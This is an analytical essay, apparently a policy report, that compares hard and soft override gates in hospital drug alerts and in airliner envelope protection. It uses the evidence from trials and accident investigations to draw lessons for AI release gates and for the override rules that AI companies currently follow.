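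Some doses are so high that no patient could need them. *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, describes a leukaemia patient with a fungal lung infection. The doctor ordered the older form of the drug amphotericin B at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a dose meant for a newer form. The safe maximum for the older form was 1.5 milligrams per kilogram. A warning appeared, but it disappeared when the doctor pressed Enter. The pharmacist and the nurse also missed the error, and the patient died of a cardiac arrest within three hours of receiving the drug.

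In another of ISMP's cases, someone programmed a pump to give a two-month-old baby the opioid fentanyl at a rate per minute instead of per hour, which is 60 times too fast. The baby recovered. For errors like these, ISMP recommends a hard stop set high enough to catch only massive overdoses.

ISMP argues that the danger of a fatal overdose far outweighs a slight delay. This is convincing for these cases, but ISMP collects reports of medication errors, so it will hear more often about patients whom a hard stop would have saved than about patients who waited for a drug. The Philadelphia researchers, who were looking for delays, found ones that lasted days.

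Unlike a catastrophic dose limit, the warfarin rule blocked two drugs that some patients needed together, and a prescriber whose reason wasn't on the screen had to make a phone call that was easy to forget. A hard stop does the most harm when both of these conditions are present. Only rules with legitimate exceptions need to be lifted, and for those the hospital needs someone who can do it within minutes. Preferably, a system alerts that person automatically so that treatment doesn't depend on a busy doctor remembering to call.

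Designers can also write common exceptions into the rule. Methotrexate is dangerous if a patient with arthritis takes it daily instead of weekly, but some cancer patients need daily doses. ISMP therefore suggests that most pharmacies block all daily doses by mouth. For pharmacies that often fill cancer prescriptions, it suggests blocking only daily orders that have no stop date within five days. After his trial, Strom wanted designers to reserve hard stops for situations with no alternative, such as when a doctor prescribes the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

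A new AI model can usually wait three days without hurting anyone, so the Philadelphia delays are most relevant to urgent releases, such as a fix for a security hole that criminals are already using. Hospital studies can't test the main argument for hard blocks, that people prepare better when they know they can't override them, because a doctor sees the alert minutes after deciding on a drug, while an AI team has months to build a missing safeguard.

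### Evidence that would settle the question

A better trial would randomly assign hospitals to three versions of the same alert: a soft stop, a hard stop that a pharmacist can lift within minutes, and a hard stop with no exceptions. Researchers would count injuries from the drugs and from delays, check a sample of records for false entries, and follow every patient whose doctor gave up on the order.

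Serious injuries are rare, so the trial would have to be large. Researchers would need about 2,300 alerts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in injuries from 2 per cent of alerts to 1 per cent. Strom's team analysed 342 alerts in six months at two hospitals. At that rate, two hospitals would need about seven years to compare just two of the designs, and 14 similar hospitals would need about one year.

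No AI company makes enough major releases for such a trial, but a company could run one on minor updates. It could randomly assign each update to either a hard block or a gate that a manager may override, and tell each team which one it faces before work begins. Independent reviewers could then compare the two groups on the harm from released updates, the losses from delayed ones, and the number of problems teams fixed before reaching the gate.

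## Whether having to write a reason improves overrides

Many hospitals require clinicians to enter a reason before a risky order goes through. A similar rule would suit an AI company, since writing a reason delays a release by minutes and leaves a record for others to check. Logs of the reasons clinicians enter are discouraging, but one version of this approach worked in a large trial of antibiotic prescribing.

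### What clinicians enter

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of data from ten American sites. Clinicians overrode 91 per cent of 3.1 million interaction alerts. Two sites required a reason for every override. At the other eight, clinicians gave a reason for about 37 per cent of overrides.

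Each site offered a menu of between three and 100 reasons. At the site with 100, clinicians gave a reason only 12 per cent of the time. Seven sites included reasons that make no sense for a drug interaction, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one list for every kind of alert. Clinicians picked reasons like these 84,911 times, about 4 per cent of all the reasons given. The true share of careless answers is probably higher, because someone who always clicks the top item will often pick a plausible reason.

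Three kinds of reason made up 78 per cent of the total: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. One site supplied two-thirds of all the reasons, so these shares largely reflect the options on its menu. Urgency, a common argument for allowing overrides, accounted for about 0.3 per cent, but only four sites listed it as an option.

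Letting people type their own reason doesn't guarantee a better one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu in 38 per cent of them, and in 43 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. They also made 13,461 entries in the software's free-text box, and 68 per cent of these were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

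Yet when two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides, they judged 79 per cent appropriate, so clinicians can make a sound decision and still record a worthless reason. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians chose "other" for 80 of 496 overrides and left the explanation blank, but reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of those 80. Leaving the explanation blank mainly created work for the reviewers, who had to search the notes for what the clinician could have typed in a few seconds.

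### Promises to monitor

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the two most common reasons for overriding an alert were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drugs before. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* examined 6,551 overrides at one hospital and found that 33 per cent came with a promise to monitor the patient and another 27 per cent with a promise to adjust the dose.

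*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* checked whether clinicians kept such promises. It looked at 121 overrides that it had judged appropriate and in which the clinician had promised to monitor the patient. Only 43 of the patients (35.5 per cent) got the relevant test in time, which for a patient on warfarin meant a clotting test within three weeks. Clinicians who promised to adjust a dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. Of the 78 who wrote that the patient already tolerated the combination, 15 had no good basis for saying so, because the patient had not been taking the newer drug for long enough.

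Fewer overrides count as appropriate if clinicians must also do what they said they would. Reviewers judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate, but clinicians took the intended action in only 214 of those cases. Counting only those 214 lowers the appropriate share from 68 to 43 per cent. In the decision model, overriding is worthwhile at 68 per cent as long as a false pass does less than 2.1 times as much harm as a false block. At 43 per cent, the limit is about 0.8 times.

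Senior prescribers followed through less often. Staff physicians took the intended action after 47 per cent of their appropriate overrides, compared with 75 per cent for other prescribers. The study covered only frequent overriders and did not adjust for which actions they had promised, so the gap may not be typical.

Poor software explains some of the lapses. Wright and colleagues found only one site where a clinician could order the monitoring from the alert, and only for a few interactions. Everywhere else, monitoring took a separate order, which a busy doctor can forget. Clinicians also gave reasons such as "defer to pharmacist" for tens of thousands of overrides, although the software didn't necessarily pass the question to the pharmacist. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports that even pharmacists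 who do see the reasons often find them ambiguous.

### The antibiotic trial

The best evidence that a written reason can change behaviour comes from a trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in JAMA in 2016. Antibiotics do not work against the viruses that cause colds and flu, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. The trial measured how often 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles prescribed antibiotics to adults whose diagnosis did not justify them.

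Every clinician received some education on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the following measures for 18 months:

- **Suggested alternatives.** When a clinician began to order an antibiotic, the screen offered other treatments.
- **Accountable justification.** The software asked the clinician to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If the clinician typed nothing, the record showed that no justification had been given. Cancelling the order avoided the note.
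- **Peer comparison.** A monthly email compared the clinician's rate of unnecessary prescribing with the lowest rates among colleagues. It named those with the lowest rates "top performers" and told everyone else that they were not.

Practices could receive several measures at once, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate their effects. The table gives the estimated share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription.

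| | Start | Month 18 | Extra fall compared with controls, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

Accountable justification and peer comparison both had a clear effect, while suggested alternatives may have had none. But the three intervals overlap a good deal, so the trial does not show that justification works better than the other two.

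Prescribing fell by 18 points in the justification group, but it also fell by 11 points among the controls, perhaps because of the education, a long-term trend or the knowledge that researchers were watching. The written reason can account for only the other seven points, which is still a large effect given that prescribing among the controls ended at 13 per cent.

An earlier pilot of the same three measures, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that none of them had a significant effect on these prescriptions. But the rate of these prescriptions across the whole pilot fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent, which left little room for differences between groups. A later review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, quotes an odds ratio of 0.98 from the pilot, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29.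 The pilot is therefore compatible with a measure that more than halves the odds of a prescription, so it does little to undermine the larger trial.

A more serious gap is that the main result covers only patients who did not need antibiotics. In the decision model, it shows that a written reason lowers b, the chance of a bad override, but not how it affects a, the chance of a good one. A prompt that also discouraged doctors from writing necessary prescriptions would have looked just as successful on this measure.

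### After the prompts stopped

Jeffrey Linder and colleagues followed the same clinicians for another year after the measures ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent in the justification group and fell from 14.2 to 11.8 per cent among controls. By the end of the year, the justification group's rate was no longer significantly lower than the controls' rate. The peer comparison group's rate rose only from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent and was still significantly lower than the controls' rate. The follow-up used its own model, so its starting rates differ slightly from those at the end of the trial.

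Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians soon noticed when the prompts disappeared but were less likely to notice a missing monthly email. The emails may also have led some doctors to see careful prescribing as part of who they were. Jason Doctor, one of the researchers, said in *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Healio, 2017) that such measures should stay in place because they are cheap.

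A more recent trial had similar but less clear-cut results. At 60 practices, it compared education alone with alerts against unnecessary care for older patients (I.M. Matters, *Decision support intervention for clinicians helped decrease low-value care*, 2024). One alert warned doctors that if they ordered a prostate cancer test without a justification, the patient's record would show an unnecessary test. These tests fell by 9 per cent and unnecessary urine tests by nearly 6 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*. In the year after the alerts stopped, the effect on prostate tests faded but the effect on urine tests lasted (HealthDay, *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained*, 2025). The alerts also mentioned medical harms and what other doctors do, so the request for a reason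 may explain only part of the effect.

### Why a reason works in one place and not another

The antibiotic prompt differed from the usual override menu in three ways. First, colleagues could read the reason. Second, the reason had to be about a particular patient, and an unnecessary antibiotic is hard to justify in a sentence. Third, the decision came up fairly rarely. Each clinician averaged about 30 visits of the kind the trial counted during the follow-up year, whereas the typical primary care clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study got nearly 1,000 drug warnings a year.

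At the Saudi hospitals, by contrast, each inpatient order set off more than three alerts. People who have to explain their decisions that often will look for the fastest way past the screen, and if nobody reads what they write in a free-text box, they can type anything.

An override prompt described as "accountable" can still require little justification. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It asked for an "accountable justification", but doctors could pick one from a menu, and the most common choice was that they would measure the blood pressure again. They overrode 60 per cent of the alerts and put off another 15 per cent until the next visit, an option that required no justification. The alert, a type the software calls a BPA, appeared as soon as a doctor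 opened the patient's record, and one doctor wrote in the comment box, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

The alert still did some good. In its trial, patients whose doctors saw it were more likely to get the recommended kind of treatment (50 per cent, against 35 per cent of other patients), and their blood pressure fell more. The advice may have helped even though the menu of reasons added little.

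No trial has separated the effect of knowing someone will read the reason from the effect of having to type it. The antibiotic prompt may have worked only because cancelling the order was less trouble than explaining it. Old habits returned once the prompts stopped, which fits either explanation. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a new trial in 181 practices that will compare a plain warning about overdose risk with the same warning plus a justification prompt. But the trial adds a second prompt at the same time and has no group whose reasons stay hidden, so it won't separate the two effects.

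### Reasons as complaints about the gate

Written reasons can be useful even if they don't deter anyone from overriding. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined alerts that encouraged doctors to treat diabetes less aggressively in patients over 75. The alerts had no significant effect on prescribing. Comments were optional, and clinicians left them on only 764 of 66,634 alerts, but they helped explain why the alerts failed. In 308 comments clinicians disagreed with the guideline, and in 203 they objected that the alert had come at the wrong time or to the wrong person.

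People who comment are unlikely to be typical, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each complaint is. The comments are still good leads for whoever maintains the alerts, as are the 411,782 overrides in Wright and colleagues' data that clinicians attributed to an insignificant or inaccurate warning. An AI company that keeps getting the same complaint about a test should check the test before blaming the people who override it.

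### Would it work on executives?

Two of the three conditions are easy to meet for major AI releases, because the releases are rare and each one needs its own explanation. The third condition, that someone reads the explanation, depends on the company. At NASA, the officials responsible for Challenger's launch never heard about the O-ring waivers.

The effect could also be weaker for executives than for doctors. A doctor gains little from an unnecessary prescription, while an executive may gain a great deal from a launch and has staff who can draft a persuasive case for it. It is also much easier to explain away an ambiguous test result than to justify an antibiotic for a cold.

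A company could test whether written reasons improve overrides by using minor updates that fail a gate. For each update, it would randomly require the manager to pick a reason from a menu, type one that goes into a file, or type one that goes the same day to a named colleague outside the launch team. If both typed versions help equally, the benefit comes from the effort of writing, but if only the third helps, it comes from having a colleague read the reason.

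Independent reviewers would again have to judge every stopped update. Suppose that, in the decision model's starting case, requiring a written reason cut the override rate from 80 to 70 per cent for acceptable releases and from 20 to 10 per cent for unacceptable ones. Overrides would then be worthwhile up to a loss of 16 times C instead of nine. If the requirement instead halved both rates, the limit would stay at nine times C, and the company would have half as many overrides, with the same proportion of them for acceptable releases.

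The company would need about 200 unacceptable updates in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in bad overrides from 20 to 10 per cent. If 30 per cent of stopped updates are unacceptable, each group would need roughly 650 stopped updates, so several companies might have to pool their data.

A chief executive who overrides a gate will often promise a further test or a better safeguard by some date, much as a doctor promises to monitor a patient, but the executive's promise is easier to check. If executives kept only one of their first ten promises, that alone would be strong evidence that they break most of them.

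## What aircraft flight limits show when the sensor is wrong

Doctors can often tell that an alert is wrong because they know the patient. Pilots may have only seconds to realize that a computer is acting on false data, and on some aircraft they cannot simply overrule it. Accident investigators have reconstructed several such cases in detail, so these cases are useful for studying what a hard block does when the measurement it relies on is wrong.

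### Hard limits and soft limits

An airliner is safe only within a certain range of speeds, angles and loads, called its flight envelope. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the aircraft stalls and the wings lose much of their lift. Another limit is on the load on the structure, measured in g. The wings support the aircraft's weight in level flight, which is 1 g, and two and a half times its weight in a 2.5 g pull-up.

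On older airliners, mechanical linkages connected the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. The computers can also block commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe operating limits, a feature called envelope protection. According to Airbus, which brought the technology to its airliners with the A320 in 1988, its limits cover angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and load. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back cannot exceed 2.5 g, although the structure has a 50 per cent safety margin and should survive about 3.8 g.

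Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, has soft limits. As the aircraft slows towards a stall, the control column gets heavier, and the pilot has to keep pulling to fly any slower. If the aircraft banks too steeply, the control wheel pushes back. The pilot can exceed either limit with enough force, or use a guarded switch to take direct control of the aircraft. In a statement quoted by FlightGlobal, Boeing describes the pilots as "the final authority for flying the airplane". The Boeing limits are therefore gates that the pilot can override with physical effort, whereas the Airbus limit is a hard block for the pilot.

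Part of the difference comes from engineering. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, explain that a conventional aircraft tends to return to the speed its pilot has set, and that certification rules require this. An Airbus tends to hold its flight path, even if its speed drifts. Airbus therefore needed firm limits at the edges of the flight envelope to show that its design was equally safe. Boeing's software kept the traditional behaviour, so it could use softer limits.

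### The argument between Airbus and the pilots' union

*A Tribute to Bernard Ziegler* (Malinge, 2021) reports that Ziegler, the test pilot who led engineering at Airbus, championed the new controls because he expected them to prevent loss-of-control accidents. Ziegler told FlightGlobal that some airlines instruct pilots to obey a "pull up" warning even when the pilots can see that there is no danger. He asked why the response should not be automated if airlines want unquestioning obedience.

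John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Aviation Today that an airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career, so few have any feel for flying near 2.5 g. With a hard limit, he argued, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back without judging how much is too much. The aircraft takes up the best angle of attack, retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust.

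Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted pilots to be able to use the structural strength that Airbus held back. He wrote that overloading the structure is dangerous, but that the structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He proposed a button on the stick that pilots could press up to twice, gaining an extra half g each time. Lauber replied that another half g could turn the start of a stall into a full stall, and that there was no data to base training for the button on.

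Rogers also argued that pilots might need to exceed the limits after flying into the wake of another aircraft. But in a 2010 simulator study that Niedermeier and Lambregts describe, many pilots made a wake encounter worse by moving the stick strongly and abruptly, even though they knew they might hit a wake. This was most common among pilots with little fly-by-wire experience, so training might help.

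Supporters of overrides most often cite China Airlines flight 006. In February 1985 the Boeing 747, which had no envelope protection, lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. It slowed, rolled over and fell more than 31,000 feet. The crew pulled about 5 g, which tore large pieces off the tail, but they landed safely and only two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives this argument less support than it seems to. The two heaviest loads, 4.8 and 5.1 g, came at about 30,600 and 19,100 feet, when the aircraft was in cloud and the captain did not know which way up it was. By his account, one pull slowed the aircraft to between 80 and 100 knots, far below its normal stall speed of about 155. He regained control only after he came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet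 and saw the horizon. A 2.5 g limit might have deepened the dive, but stall protection might have shortened it. Lauber adds that an Airbus autopilot would have descended to maintain speed, so the dive might never have begun.

### A limit that helped and hindered

US Airways flight 1549 is an example of a hard limit working on accurate data. In January 2009, the A320 lost nearly all thrust after hitting a flock of geese near New York, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

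The protection probably helped him. On an Airbus, pulling the stick fully back commands an angle of attack generally below the angle at which the wing gives the most lift, so he could do this with little risk of a stall. A warning would have been less useful. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* reports that 15 ground-proximity alerts sounded in the last 300 feet and suppressed the spoken low-speed warning.

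But the same protection inhibited the flare, in which a pilot raises the nose just before touchdown to soften the landing. The pilots had no training on this effect, though people need to know how a limit will behave even when they cannot override it. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) found that the aircraft may respond less to the stick in this mode and recommended that airlines teach Airbus pilots about it.

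### When the protection switches off

The Airbus limits apply only while the computers have data that they classify as valid. The rules by which the computers turn a pilot's commands into movements are called control laws, and an Airbus has three main ones. On the A330, the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. In Normal Law, every protection is available. Three sensors measure the angle of attack, and the computers compare their readings 25 times a second.
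2. If one reading differs too much from the middle one for more than a second, the computers reject the data unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight. The crew gets no warning about this.
3. If certain faults add up, the computers switch to Alternate Law, which keeps only some of the protections.
4. In Direct Law, the stick moves the control surfaces directly and no protection remains.

Handing control back to the pilots is safer because a computer with full authority over the flight path can do a great deal of harm if it acts on bad data. But the pilots then lose their protection in the middle of an emergency. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the aircraft switched to Alternate Law. The co-pilot held the nose up for long periods, the crew ignored the stall warning, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea. In Normal Law, the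 computers would have limited the angle of attack.

Pilots can also fail to notice that a protection has switched on. In 2000, turbulence triggered the angle-of-attack protection on an A340 over the North Atlantic, and no sound or message alerted the crew. They left the stick alone for 18 seconds, and the aircraft climbed 2,400 feet, passing through the altitude of another airliner nearby. A slight push on the stick would have ended the protection.

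### False data from one sensor

In October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down in the first of two dives. Almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The dives injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the cause in *In-flight upset* (2011).

One of the three data units had begun sending brief false readings, or spikes, among its correct ones. The computers normally averaged the angle-of-attack readings from the first two units. If either differed too much from the middle reading of the three, they ignored both for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value. They then accepted the next pair of readings without checking them against the third. Before the first dive, a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spike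 was 50.6, so the computers used an average of about 26. They reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down.

The pilots' sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first dive and 2.8 seconds in the second. An override is useful only when someone has time to use it, and in the first dive nobody could have understood the problem and reached a switch in time.

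Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the software without finding the flaw. The ATSB found no other dive from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate that met the certification standard for a fault this severe. Airbus then redesigned the software. A fault this rare is a poor argument against hard limits if the limits prevent more accidents than it causes, but it shows that careful testing can miss a combination nobody has thought of.

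Boeing's design had a similar problem. In 2005 a 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched up to nearly 20 degrees after a backup sensor failed and faulty software resumed using another that had already failed. Soft limits don't protect an aircraft from false data if its basic control system uses the same data.

### Two wrong sensors against one right one

Comparing three sensors works well when only one is wrong, but if two are wrong in the same way, the computers reject the correct one. Airbus foresaw this when it designed the A330 and A340 but classed two simultaneous failures as "extremely improbable", which in certification means less than once in a billion flight hours.

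That would be reasonable if sensors failed independently. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of freezing on a given flight, two particular sensors would freeze together by coincidence about once in ten billion flights. But if damp and cold froze both together on one flight in a million, the pair would fail 10,000 times as often as the calculation predicts. These figures are invented, but sensors on the smaller A320 family did freeze together.

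In November 2008 a crew was checking an A320 near Perpignan, France, before its return to the owner. Someone had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that water inside two of the angle-of-attack sensors froze in flight. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. The crew deliberately slowed down to test the stall protection. The protection never activated, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

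Six years later, frozen sensors had the opposite effect on Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board. Two sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The reading was harmless at first, but the protection activates at a lower angle as the aircraft flies faster. When that threshold fell to 4.2 degrees, the frozen reading exceeded it. The co-pilot switched off the autopilot, and the protection pushed the nose down until the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute.

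The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at 27,000 feet. BFU (2015), the interim report of Germany's air accident investigators, describes how the crew then had to keep the stick more than halfway back to fly level, with no procedure for this in their handbook. They exchanged messages with technicians on the ground, who first suggested switching off the third data unit if necessary. That unit had the correct reading, and switching it off changed nothing.

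The technicians then checked the values from each sensor and suspected that the first two had frozen. About 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off the second data unit. Because the computers had already rejected the third, this put the aircraft into Alternate Law, which turned off the protection. The crew could fly normally again and landed safely about 50 minutes later.

Frozen sensors caused both types of gate error. They led to a false pass at Perpignan, where they hid a real stall, and a false block on the Lufthansa flight, where they made safe flight look like a stall.

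The Lufthansa crew had found a way around a hard limit, and within five weeks Airbus made it an official procedure. It told operators of the A320 family to switch off two of the three data units if the same fault occurred, and warned that pulling the stick all the way back might not be enough to stop the descent. European regulators made the procedure compulsory the next day. An earlier FAA directive describes an aircraft on which all the angle-of-attack sensors jammed during a climb and activated the protection. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) went further and covers replacement of the sensors themselves.

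Rogers and Lauber had argued mostly about whether pilots should be able to pull harder than 2.5 g. The Lufthansa flight provides a better reason for an override, which is to escape a limit acting on false data. A single switch like the 777's might have saved the crew most of an hour. But a pilot who used it by mistake would lose the protection, as the Air France crew did.

### A single sensor and a poor substitute

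Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, not to hold it within a limit, so it was not envelope protection in the strict sense. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

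The pilots could override MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used, but neither crew managed to save their aircraft. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. The comparison can detect a fault but can't identify which sensor is wrong.

Working sensors can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed fast on a wet runway in Warsaw. The pilot selected reverse thrust and the wing panels that help slow the aircraft, but the computers blocked both until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The wings were still producing lift, so the switches in the landing gear did not register a touchdown, and the wheels were sliding on water instead of turning. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The sensors worked correctly, but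 the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels were poor measures of whether the aircraft had landed.

### Has envelope protection made flying safer?

Airbus says loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent on the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. Those aircraft are also newer in other ways, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

Malinge, Airbus's chief product safety officer, gives figures that allow a rough check. They compare fourth-generation jets, which have envelope protection, with third-generation jets, which do not. The row for other causes comes from subtraction, assuming the loss-of-control figures count only fatal accidents.

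| Fatal accidents per million flights | Third generation | Fourth generation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.07 | 0.01 | 86% |
| Other causes | 0.08 | 0.03 | 63% |
| All causes | 0.15 | 0.04 | 73% |

If loss of control had fallen only as much as other accidents, its rate would now be about 0.026 per million flights. The actual rate is about 60 per cent lower, which is a fairer estimate of the protection's effect than 89 per cent. That estimate could still be too low, because a pilot who can safely pull the stick fully back may also avoid hitting a mountain, and such crashes are counted under other causes. The estimate is also very uncertain, because fourth-generation jets had made 212 million flights by 2021, so a rate of 0.01 per million represents about two accidents. One more would raise the rate by half.

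Stall accidents provide stronger evidence. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. If fly-by-wire aircraft had made a fifth of the flights and been no safer than others, the chance of this would be about one in 400. If they had made a tenth, it would be about one in 17. The next two stall accidents, at Perpignan and over the Atlantic, did involve fly-by-wire aircraft, but in both cases sensor faults had left the crew without working stall protection.

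None of this shows that hard limits are better than soft ones. A quarter of the fourth-generation jets in Malinge's figures are not Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, and some of these are Boeings with soft limits.

### How to settle the dispute

Comparing the accident records of Airbus and Boeing would take far too long. If one design had a loss-of-control rate of 0.01 per million flights and the other had half that, researchers would need about 4.7 billion flights with each design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is 22 times as many flights as all fourth-generation jets flew in their first 33 years.

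A simulator trial would be more practical. Researchers could randomly assign airline pilots to the same simulated aircraft with hard limits, soft limits, or hard limits and an override switch. Some pilots would face a mountain or a violent wake, and others would face sensors that froze or gave false spikes. These emergencies would be mixed with many ordinary flights so that pilots did not expect trouble every time. The researchers would count crashes, stalls and structural failures, then weight each result by how often that emergency occurs on real flights, because a design that does better near mountains may do worse when sensors freeze.

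Investigators could search 777 flight recorder data for every occasion on which a pilot pushed through a soft limit, and ask independent reviewers whether it was justified, as hospital researchers did with drug alerts. If the reviewers almost never found a good reason, a hard limit would rarely block a justified override. If most of the justified overrides involved false data, Airbus could keep its hard limits and add a quick way to switch them off.

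### Capability tests as sensors

A capability test works like a sensor. Nobody can directly observe how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon, so a company relies on test scores, which can mislead in similar ways to sensor readings. A test on which every new model scores close to the maximum is like a frozen sensor, since it cannot register further gains in ability. A quiz about laboratory work may be accurate but still a poor substitute for what the company needs to know, like the switches at Warsaw, which is one reason Anthropic's biological threshold became ambiguous.

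A hard block therefore needs several measurements that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Suppose three tests each miss 10 per cent of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, all three tests will miss only 1 dangerous model in 1,000. But if half of each test's misses have a shared cause, such as one team using the same weak prompts in every test, all three will miss about 5 per cent of dangerous models, or 50 times as many. Running more tests of the same kind would barely help, but a test by another team with different methods might.

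The company also has to decide in advance what happens when the tests disagree. An Airbus may switch off its protection when its sensors disagree, because it has to keep flying and the pilots can take over. A company can usually delay a new model, so for the most serious harms the block should stay in place while someone investigates. If disagreement lifted the block, a team that wanted to launch would benefit from conflicting results.

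Two passes should not automatically outvote one failure either, since the rejected sensor on the Lufthansa flight was right. But a company that treated every failure as final would block many good models. If each of three independent tests wrongly fails an acceptable model 10 per cent of the time, at least one of them will fail it 27 per cent of the time. A disagreement should start an investigation that can end in release or a block, and the investigators need more than a list of passes and failures. The Lufthansa technicians worked out what was wrong because they could see each sensor's reading.

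## Who can override a release gate under current company rules and laws

When a model's tests disagree at OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether the model may go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer make that decision together.

Neither company has a formal waiver for a model that fails a gate. They have little need for one, because their release conditions are matters of judgement, such as whether safeguards reduce a risk far enough. Whoever judges that a model meets the condition can release it, and the decision is recorded as a pass rather than an exception.

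### OpenAI's chief executive has the final say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks a danger under the framework only if the harm would be immediate or have no feasible remedy. The case for a hard block is strongest for releases that pose these dangers.

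OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A High model could make an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon, while a Critical model could create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model during development.

A decision on a release goes through these steps:

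1. OpenAI runs automated tests. For each one it has fixed a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It weighs all the evidence, so the score alone doesn't settle the question, and it can ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials.
3. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
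4. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

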